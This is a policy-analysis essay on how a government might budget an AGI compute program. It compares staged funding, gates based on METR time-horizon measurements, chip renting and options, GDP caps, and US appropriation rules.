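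According to GAO, experts also tend to give ranges that are too narrow, covering only 60 to 85 percent of the possible outcomes. If the range from 1e27 to 1e30 FLOP covers 70 percent of the outcomes rather than 90, the 70th percentile rises from $590 billion to $1.1 trillion and the mean rises to about $51 trillion. GAO's *Assumptions, Sensitivity, and Risk Analysis* also warns that advocates, who make the problem worse, tend to underestimate the technical challenges of a new system. The people who know most about training large models mostly work for companies that a national program would pay.

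Even agencies with long records do not estimate costs especially well. GAO looked at 53 major NASA projects since 2009 that had finished development or were in its last phase, and 23 of them (43 percent) had overrun their baselines by 15 percent or more, the level that requires a report to Congress. If every baseline had been a true 70th percentile, only about 30 percent of the projects should have run over at all. NASA can approve budgets below that level, so this is not a clean test, but it gives little reason to think the percentiles were too cautious.

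A government that funds the program all at once has to judge how much compute AGI will need, even if it never writes down a probability distribution. If it appropriates $62 billion for AGI, it is betting that 1e28 FLOP will be enough. Writing down the distribution at least lets other people see the bet and argue with it. GAO's method for drones also relies partly on interviews with experts.

The table shows how much each result depends on the judgment. It keeps the median at 3.2e28 FLOP and changes only the width of the 90 percent interval.

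| Width of the 90% interval | 50th percentile | 70th percentile | 80th percentile | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100x | $196 billion | $410 billion | $640 billion | $520 billion |
| 1,000x | $196 billion | $590 billion | $1.15 trillion | $1.8 trillion |
| 10,000x | $196 billion | $850 billion | $2.1 trillion | $9.9 trillion |

The 70th percentile only roughly doubles from the narrowest interval to the widest, while the mean grows nineteenfold. So a government unsure about the interval's width can still make some use of the 70th percentile, but should probably ignore the mean.

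Budgeting at a higher percentile does not protect against a wrong median. If the width stays at 1,000x, a median of 1e28 FLOP puts the 70th percentile at about $190 billion, and a median of 1e29 puts it at about $1.9 trillion. Forecasters' medians differ by at least this tenfold gap. A budget office could defend "several hundred billion dollars, if the median is about right", but it would have a hard time defending a figure as precise as $590 billion.

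## Would funding the program in stages cost less?

A government could spend less on average by funding the program in stages. It would build a small cluster, train a model on it, and pay for a larger cluster only if the model fell short of AGI. A budget of $620 billion pays for a final run of 1e29 FLOP, which has a 71 percent chance of being enough under the illustrative distribution. Releasing the same money in three stages would leave that chance unchanged and reduce average spending to about $454 billion.

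| Stage | Added cost | Chance that the program gets this far | Average spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build for 1e27 FLOP | $6.2 billion | 100% | $6.2 billion |
| Expand to 1e28 FLOP | $55.8 billion | 95% | $53 billion |
| Expand to 1e29 FLOP | $558 billion | 71% | $395 billion |
| Total | $620 billion | | $454 billion |

The program keeps its existing chips at each expansion, so it pays only for the additional ones. If it had to buy a complete new cluster each time, the average cost would be $504 billion.

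All of the $166 billion saving comes from the 29 percent of cases in which 1e28 FLOP or less is enough. In the other 71 percent, the program spends the full $620 billion, and in some of those cases it still doesn't achieve AGI. Staging therefore lowers the average cost but not the maximum. A legislature that would never approve the last $558 billion would be paying $62 billion for a 29 percent chance of AGI.

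The position of the gates matters more than their number. Skipping the gate at 1e27 FLOP and building for 1e28 straight away would raise the average cost by less than $3 billion, because the program has only a 5 percent chance of stopping at 1e27. A single gate at the median of 3.2e28 FLOP saves more than the two gates in the table combined. With that gate, the government spends $196 billion, then another $424 billion in half of the cases, for an average of $408 billion. If it could expand in tiny steps and stop as soon as it succeeded, the average would be about $290 billion, but every gate takes time.

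### What waiting costs

Leicht expects the price of his $500 billion project to rise by about $100 billion for every six months of delay, according to the summary of Reed's (2026) interview with him. If each gate took six months, a 100-day training run would use more than half of that time, and officials would need the rest to test the model and decide.

A delay raises the bill only if the program goes on to buy more chips. A program that continued past both gates in the table would pay an extra $200 billion. It has a 95 percent chance of continuing after the first gate and a 71 percent chance of continuing after the second, so the average cost of delay is about $166 billion. This matches the expected saving, so the two gates roughly break even. The single gate at 3.2e28 FLOP costs $50 billion in delay on average and saves $212 billion, so it is still clearly worth having.

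Leicht's $100 billion is 20 percent of his budget, so it may make more sense to treat it as a percentage. If each gate raised the price of everything not yet bought by 20 percent, the three-stage program would cost $639 billion on average, slightly more than committing all the money at once. The program with one gate would cost $450 billion.

Whether either version applies depends on the program's goal. Leicht wants to match the leading American companies, which keep adding chips, so a program that starts later has more catching up to do. The interview's summary includes no calculation for the figure, but the reasoning is sound for a program that aims to match those companies.

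Waiting should make the job cheaper for a program whose only goal is to reach a particular level of capability. If chips improve 1.3-fold a year, as Berg and Ho assume, and each gate takes six months, the average cost of the three stages falls from $454 billion to about $357 billion. Better algorithms help even more. If algorithms become three times as efficient in the year that the two gates take, a 1e29 FLOP run can do what 3e29 would have done at the start, and the program's chance of success rises from 71 to 86 percent. But chips don't get cheaper every year, as the memory shortage of 2026 showed, and staff cost about $8 billion for every six months of waiting on Leicht's budget.

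A US program might have neither of these goals. If its goal is to get AGI before China does, the main drawback of a six-month gate is a higher chance of coming second, which is hard to express in dollars.

Six months is also optimistic unless the buildings and power are ready. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that 18 to 24 months is realistic for a big data center. If a program started building only after each gate, two gates could add three or four years, and at Leicht's rate each would cost at least $300 billion. The government could avoid most of this delay by preparing the full site at the start and staging only the chips. If hardware is 80 percent of the cost, as in Berg and Ho's calculation, this means committing $124 billion up front for land, buildings and power. The three-stage program would then cost $487 billion on average, $133 billion less than buying everything at once. The government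 could probably also sell an empty site with a working grid connection.

### Does half a program buy anything?

Leicht has a more basic objection to doing less than the full project. He argues that a project that aims for the frontier and misses leaves its sponsors with a "fast-follower", a company that stays some months behind the leaders. He thinks this is the wrong thing to own whether the United States restricts its best models or keeps selling access to them. If it restricts them, a follower can't see them well enough to copy them, and second place gives no protection. If it keeps selling access, other countries would do better to buy it and spend their money on using it well. He also expects followers to drop further behind, because the leading companies will have better coding agents for their own research than the ones they sell.

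He is surely right that some compromises would be pointless. If a coalition needs 3 million chips to build a frontier model, buying 300,000 would not get it a smaller share of one, because it could not build the model at all. He is also thinking of the European Commission's habit of weakening ambitious ideas until little is left.

But the sponsors of a staged program, unlike those of a half-funded one, intend to pay for the rest if they need it. The early stages might also be enough. If the illustrative distribution is even roughly right, a 29 percent chance of AGI for $62 billion would be very good value.

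Leicht also concedes that a fast-follower would have several advantages. It would slightly weaken the American companies' bargaining position, give a country secure access to models for uses that don't require the frontier, and let it train on data it doesn't want to share. In the interview with Reed, he adds that a lead of a few months may matter little for industrial research when a new product takes 24 months to leave the factory. When Reed suggested that allies could offer Washington an open-source follower as an alternative to Chinese models, Leicht replied that a follower four months behind would put the Americans "on a clock for every defensive operation", according to the transcript reposted by traeai. He meant this as a reason for Washington to object, but it also suggests that such a model would have some strategic value.

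His better argument against gates is that they weaken commitment. He wants coalition members to hand over most of their money, staff and infrastructure in a form they can't take back, because he expects the United States to try to buy off individual members. A gate would give every member a scheduled opportunity to leave, and Washington would know when to apply pressure. Researchers deciding whether to give up shares in an American company would also see that the project might end in 18 months. These problems are serious for a coalition. A single government has fewer partners who could leave, though an election can still replace it between two gates.

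### What could a gate measure?

Most stage gates release more money when a project is going well, but in the worked example the program gets more money because its last model was not AGI. Its managers can always argue that the next cluster should be enough, and the illustrative distribution supports them. After a failure at 1e28 FLOP, there is a 59 percent chance that 1e29 is enough. After a failure at 1e29, there is an 83 percent chance that 1e30 is enough, and trying it would cost another $5.6 trillion.

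Those percentages assume that some amount of compute will be enough for AGI. If there is a 20 percent chance that no amount will be, a test that identified this after the 1e28 run would save $112 billion on average. A useful test between stages therefore has to measure how far the program is from AGI, as well as whether it has reached it.

The usual candidate is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures it. METR has over a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and it pays professionals to do most of them and records how long they take. An AI system then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve showing how the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and the time horizon is the task length at which the curve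 crosses 50 percent.

Suppose that a model trained with 1e27 FLOP has a time horizon of 16 hours, and that the program's goal is a model with a horizon of 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work. The horizon must grow 125-fold. There are two simple ways to turn this into a compute requirement.

The forum post *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* plots METR's estimates of how long a task each AI model can complete against Epoch AI's estimates of the model's training compute. Across all the models, task length grows fivefold for each tenfold increase in compute. Using only four GPT models, it grows 3.2-fold. A 125-fold increase in task length would take three tenfold increases in compute at the higher rate and a little over four at the lower.

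The other way is to extrapolate from growth rates over time. If horizons double every four months, a factor of 125 takes seven doublings, or about 28 months. If the largest training runs grow four- to fivefold a year, they will be 25 to 42 times as large by then.

| Assumption | FLOP for a 2,000-hour horizon | Cost at $6.2 per 1e18 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Compute alone, 5x longer tasks per tenfold | 1e30 | $6.2 trillion |
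| Compute alone, 3.2x longer tasks per tenfold | 1.3e31 | $80 trillion |
| Four-month doubling, compute grows 4x a year | 2.5e28 | $155 billion |
| Four-month doubling, compute grows 5x a year | 4.2e28 | $260 billion |

The lowest estimate based on compute alone is about 24 times the highest estimate based on calendar time. People can use METR's data to justify a $200 billion program or to argue that the program is hopeless.

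### Why the same data give both answers

Compute and algorithms have improved together since 2019, so a chart of time horizon against compute looks much like a chart of time horizon against date. Neither chart shows how much compute and algorithms each contributed to the longer horizons. The forum post acknowledges that its fivefold figure includes an unknown amount of algorithmic progress, and it notes that Qwen2 72B has a much longer horizon than GPT-3.5 despite using about as much compute.

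Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, tried to separate the two. In their model, with every growth rate measured in logarithms,

growth in time horizon = slope × (growth in training compute + growth in algorithmic efficiency).

The slope is how much the horizon grows with compute when the algorithms stay the same. The estimate comes from two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose developers each trained several sizes with nearly the same methods. The slope is 0.454, so ten times the compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long. At that rate, a 2,000-hour horizon would take about 4e31 FLOP with the algorithms of the 1e27 model, even more than the forum post's figures imply.

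Given this slope, algorithms must have improved about 3.5x a year to produce METR's long-run trend, though the 95 percent interval runs from about 2x to 37x. If horizons double every four months, as in the recent trend, and compute grows 4.5-fold a year, the same equation implies that algorithms are improving about 22-fold a year. They may be improving that fast, but it's also possible that newer models gain more from extra compute than Llama and Qwen did, or that the fast trend won't last.

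*METR Time Horizons (2026)* argues that progress will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute spending. If the doubling time for horizons returned to 196 days, which METR (2026) found over its full series, the seven doublings would take 3.7 years instead of 2.3. The calendar method would then give 1.8e29 to 4.1e29 FLOP, or $1.1 trillion to $2.5 trillion.

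Some evidence also supports the fast trend. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes an 11-week METR investigation at Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier (range 1.3 to 3 times) and ruled out extra compute as the cause. It attributed about 80 percent of the speedup to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that percentage, so outsiders can't check it.

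The two methods estimate different costs, so both could be correct. The estimate from compute alone is roughly what a government would pay to reach a 2,000-hour horizon now, using existing algorithms. The calendar estimate is what the run would cost in 28 months if the rest of the industry kept improving its methods and the government could use them. If the government waited, private companies would pay for most of the progress.

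It can't count on that progress continuing, though. Whitfill and colleagues assume that better algorithms come from experiments, which also need compute, so halving compute growth halves the growth of time horizons. Using OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028, they project a one-month horizon at 50 percent reliability in 2033 rather than 2029. Their model leaves out the possibility that AI researchers speed up software progress without more compute. METR thinks it may have seen this effect at Anthropic.

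### Experiments worth paying for

Before its first large purchase, a program could learn a lot about the slope by training models with 1e24, 1e25 and 1e26 FLOP using 2024 methods, then repeating all three runs with 2025 methods and again with 2026 methods. Comparing models from the same year would isolate the effect of compute, while the effect of algorithms would show up between years at the same amount of compute. The nine runs add up to about 3.3e26 FLOP, or around $350 million at August's rental price for an H100. That is far less than being wrong about the last stage would cost, but the government would have to persuade companies to reveal methods that they treat as trade secrets.

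The program could continue the experiment at every gate by repeating its previous run with the latest methods. This would increase the computation by a tenth, or about ten days on the enlarged cluster. The program would also have to vary reinforcement learning separately, because a total in FLOP doesn't show how a developer divided the compute between the two kinds of training.

The existing evidence is thinner. Whitfill and colleagues had 30 data points from two model families and inferred most of the horizons from other benchmarks. A single slope fits these points well, but the gains level off somewhat for the largest models. When the researchers let the slope fall as compute grows, the slowdown in compute delays a one-week horizon by seven years instead of two. That version already looks wrong, because *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The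 Information that GPT-6 Astra can do tasks that take a person about a work week.

### How well can anyone measure a long horizon?

METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails, and the best models had begun to solve some of the hardest ones. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours.

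That noise gets much larger when a planner converts it into FLOP. Suppose again that the starting model used 1e27 FLOP. At 3.2x longer tasks per tenfold increase in compute, a starting horizon of 5 hours gives a requirement of 1.3e32 FLOP, and one of 66 hours gives 8e29, a difference of about 160 times. The calendar method is less sensitive, giving 7.6e28 and 1.2e28 FLOP for the same two horizons if compute grows 4.5-fold a year. In March, METR (2026) fixed a modeling mistake, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent. On the 3.2x slope, a 20 percent lower horizon raises the requirement by more than half.

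METR has since added longer tasks, an update that Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The full title adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. By Faisal's account, horizons now double every 3.6 months. If a 1e27 FLOP model starts at 40 hours and follows that trend, the calendar estimate falls to between 1e28 and 1.5e28 FLOP, less than half the estimate from a 16-hour start. If a gate relied on this measure alone, its result could change because METR had written new tasks.

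A model with a 2,000-hour horizon would not necessarily be AGI either. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, while most jobs involve other people, background knowledge and goals that nobody has fully specified. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes some tasks that need judgment. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful.

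Results from inside companies are also lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents succeeded at 46 percent of real research tasks of two to four hours in October, up from 23 percent in March. That suggests a 50 percent horizon of roughly three hours on OpenAI's own work, far below the benchmark figures. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap between such data and the forecasts is growing. If a program started from three hours and horizons still doubled every four months, the calendar method would give 8e28 to 1.5e29 FLOP. It would give more if Naam is right that horizons are growing more slowly.

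So a gate should probably use real work chosen by people outside the program, with time horizons as a supplement. The officials running it should also write down beforehand which results would justify the next purchase, because after spending $196 billion they will be tempted to accept almost any result as justification.

### Is AGI one large project away?

*Roadmap to a Roadmap*, a 2020 workshop paper by Levin and Maas, offers a broader test by examining how a government could tell that AGI had reached its "runway", the point at which researchers have solved the main theoretical problems and a huge engineering project could finish the job within a few years. Before that point, more money buys little progress. Levin and Maas write that the US government could have spent 40 percent of GDP on nuclear physics in 1932 and probably still not have had a bomb by 1935.

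They list six signs of a runway. Researchers have divided the remaining problem into defined parts, and they can estimate how performance grows with compute, data and other inputs. Progress depends more on things that money can buy than on rare insights. Teams can try several approaches at once and quickly find out whether each one works. Finally, well-informed companies and governments behave as if AGI were close.

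In 2020, Levin and Maas took the fact that no AI lab had even multibillion-dollar annual funding as evidence that AGI was not yet on the runway. By late 2026, funding levels are a much stronger sign that it is, with OpenAI alone having committed about $50 billion to one year of compute. But much of that money goes to serving customers, so it is only weak evidence about AGI.

The other signs are mixed. Feedback is fast in programming but slow in work that needs judgment. Developers can predict a model's errors from its compute fairly well, but the two methods above give compute requirements for a 2,000-hour horizon that differ by a factor of more than 20. There is also no agreed list of the problems left to solve. Given this evidence, a government could reasonably pay for the first stages, but it would be rash to treat the last stage as an engineering project with a known end.

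DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, spent about $100 million a year from 1983 to 1993 on its Strategic Computing Initiative, which Levin and Maas describe as a pursuit of what people would now call AGI. The attempt came far too early, but it cost about $1 billion in total, which the government could afford. That is a decent argument for keeping the first stage small, even if its gate saves little on average.

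### Other ways to limit the commitment

Renting chips is the simplest alternative to buying them for the early stages. At August's rental price, a 1e27 FLOP run costs about $1 billion and a 1e28 run about $10.5 billion. If the program rented chips for both and bought a cluster only for 1e29, it would spend about $450 billion on average, almost the same as in the original example, because it would own no chips to reuse in the last stage. Renting mainly saves time, but it also saves money if the program stops early. A program that succeeded at 1e28 would have spent about $12 billion instead of $62 billion.

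Large leases may be more expensive than those hourly prices suggest. Leicht reports that Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year, for xAI's Colossus cluster. The yearly price is about twice Epoch AI's estimate of the cluster's hardware cost in March 2025, although xAI may have added chips since then.

A program could also buy options, paying suppliers now for the right to buy chips later. Suppose that under the plan with one gate, suppliers want a 10 percent deposit (an invented figure) on the last $424 billion, and they keep the deposit if the government doesn't go ahead. The government would lose $42 billion in half of the cases, or $21 billion on average. If the deposit saved the program a year in the queue, it would avoid an average of $100 billion in delay costs at Leicht's rate. Suppliers might accept such terms during a shortage, when they could easily sell canceled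 chips to somebody else. If they feared a glut, they would want a much larger deposit.

The government could also buy too much equipment and recover part of the money by reselling the surplus. If it could sell the surplus for half of what it paid, staging would save only $83 billion instead of $166 billion. But resale prices would depend on how the program turned out. If AI had disappointed everyone, the government would be selling about 14 million H100-equivalents after demand for them had collapsed. If the program had succeeded early, the chips would be valuable, but the government would want to keep them to run its AGI. This also weakens the argument for staging, since a staged program that succeeded early would immediately need some of the chips it had avoided buying.

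A cap as a share of GDP limits the yearly bill without requiring anyone to measure progress. A cap at the Manhattan Project's peak of 0.4 percent would allow the United States to spend about $122 billion a year. If the program spent all of that on a growing cluster at $6.2 per 1e18 FLOP, it would have a 41 percent chance of having enough compute after one year, 54 percent after two, 62 percent after three and 71 percent after five. These figures don't count any improvement in chips or algorithms. The cap is easy to explain and enforce, but the program would spend the same amount whether AGI appears to be one year away or thirty.

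The government could instead tie the budget to the leading company's spending. For example, it could spend twice OpenAI's compute budget, or about $100 billion in 2026. If the largest runs grow 4.5-fold a year, having twice the compute is equivalent to a lead of five or six months. This rule suits a program meant to achieve parity or a modest lead, and it adjusts the budget automatically when companies find that more compute is no longer worthwhile. It would also commit taxpayers to keeping up with a company's spending during a bubble. The figures should at least become easier to verify, since Newsroom America mentions that Anthropic has gone public, and listed companies have to publish audited accounts.

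### What a legislature can promise

The US budget calendar fits badly with six-month gates. The fiscal year begins on October 1, and the president normally sends Congress a request the preceding February. A program that finished testing a model in March would miss that year's request, so under the ordinary process the money for the next stage would arrive 19 months later, in October of the following year. At Leicht's rate, that wait would cost over $300 billion. Congress can pass a supplemental appropriation much faster, but it may choose not to. If Congress is late with the regular budget, it usually extends the previous year's funding and bars agencies from starting new programs.

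Congress can avoid the wait by appropriating the money for several stages at once. An appropriation usually lasts for one year, but Congress can make it available for several years or until the agency has spent it. Congress can also bar the agency from using part of the money until a condition is met. For the program with one gate, Congress could appropriate $620 billion, release $196 billion, and hold back the other $424 billion until an independent evaluator had reported on the 3.2e28 FLOP run. The Treasury would not have to borrow the held-back money until the program had bills to pay.

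Agencies generally can't sign contracts for more than Congress has appropriated. With multiyear contracting authority, which the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission wanted for the AGI program it proposed, an agency can order several years of deliveries and fund them one year at a time. If Congress stops funding the contract, the supplier gets a cancellation fee. The contract is much like an option to buy future computing capacity, with the cancellation fee as the option's price.

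None of these arrangements binds a later Congress, which can take back money that the program has not yet committed. A held-back $424 billion would be an obvious target in any budget fight. The EU sets spending ceilings for seven years at a time, but it still adopts a budget every year, and most of the money for a project like Leicht's would have to come from national treasuries. A government can make its commitment firmer by signing contracts with large cancellation fees, but those fees reduce what it saves by stopping early.
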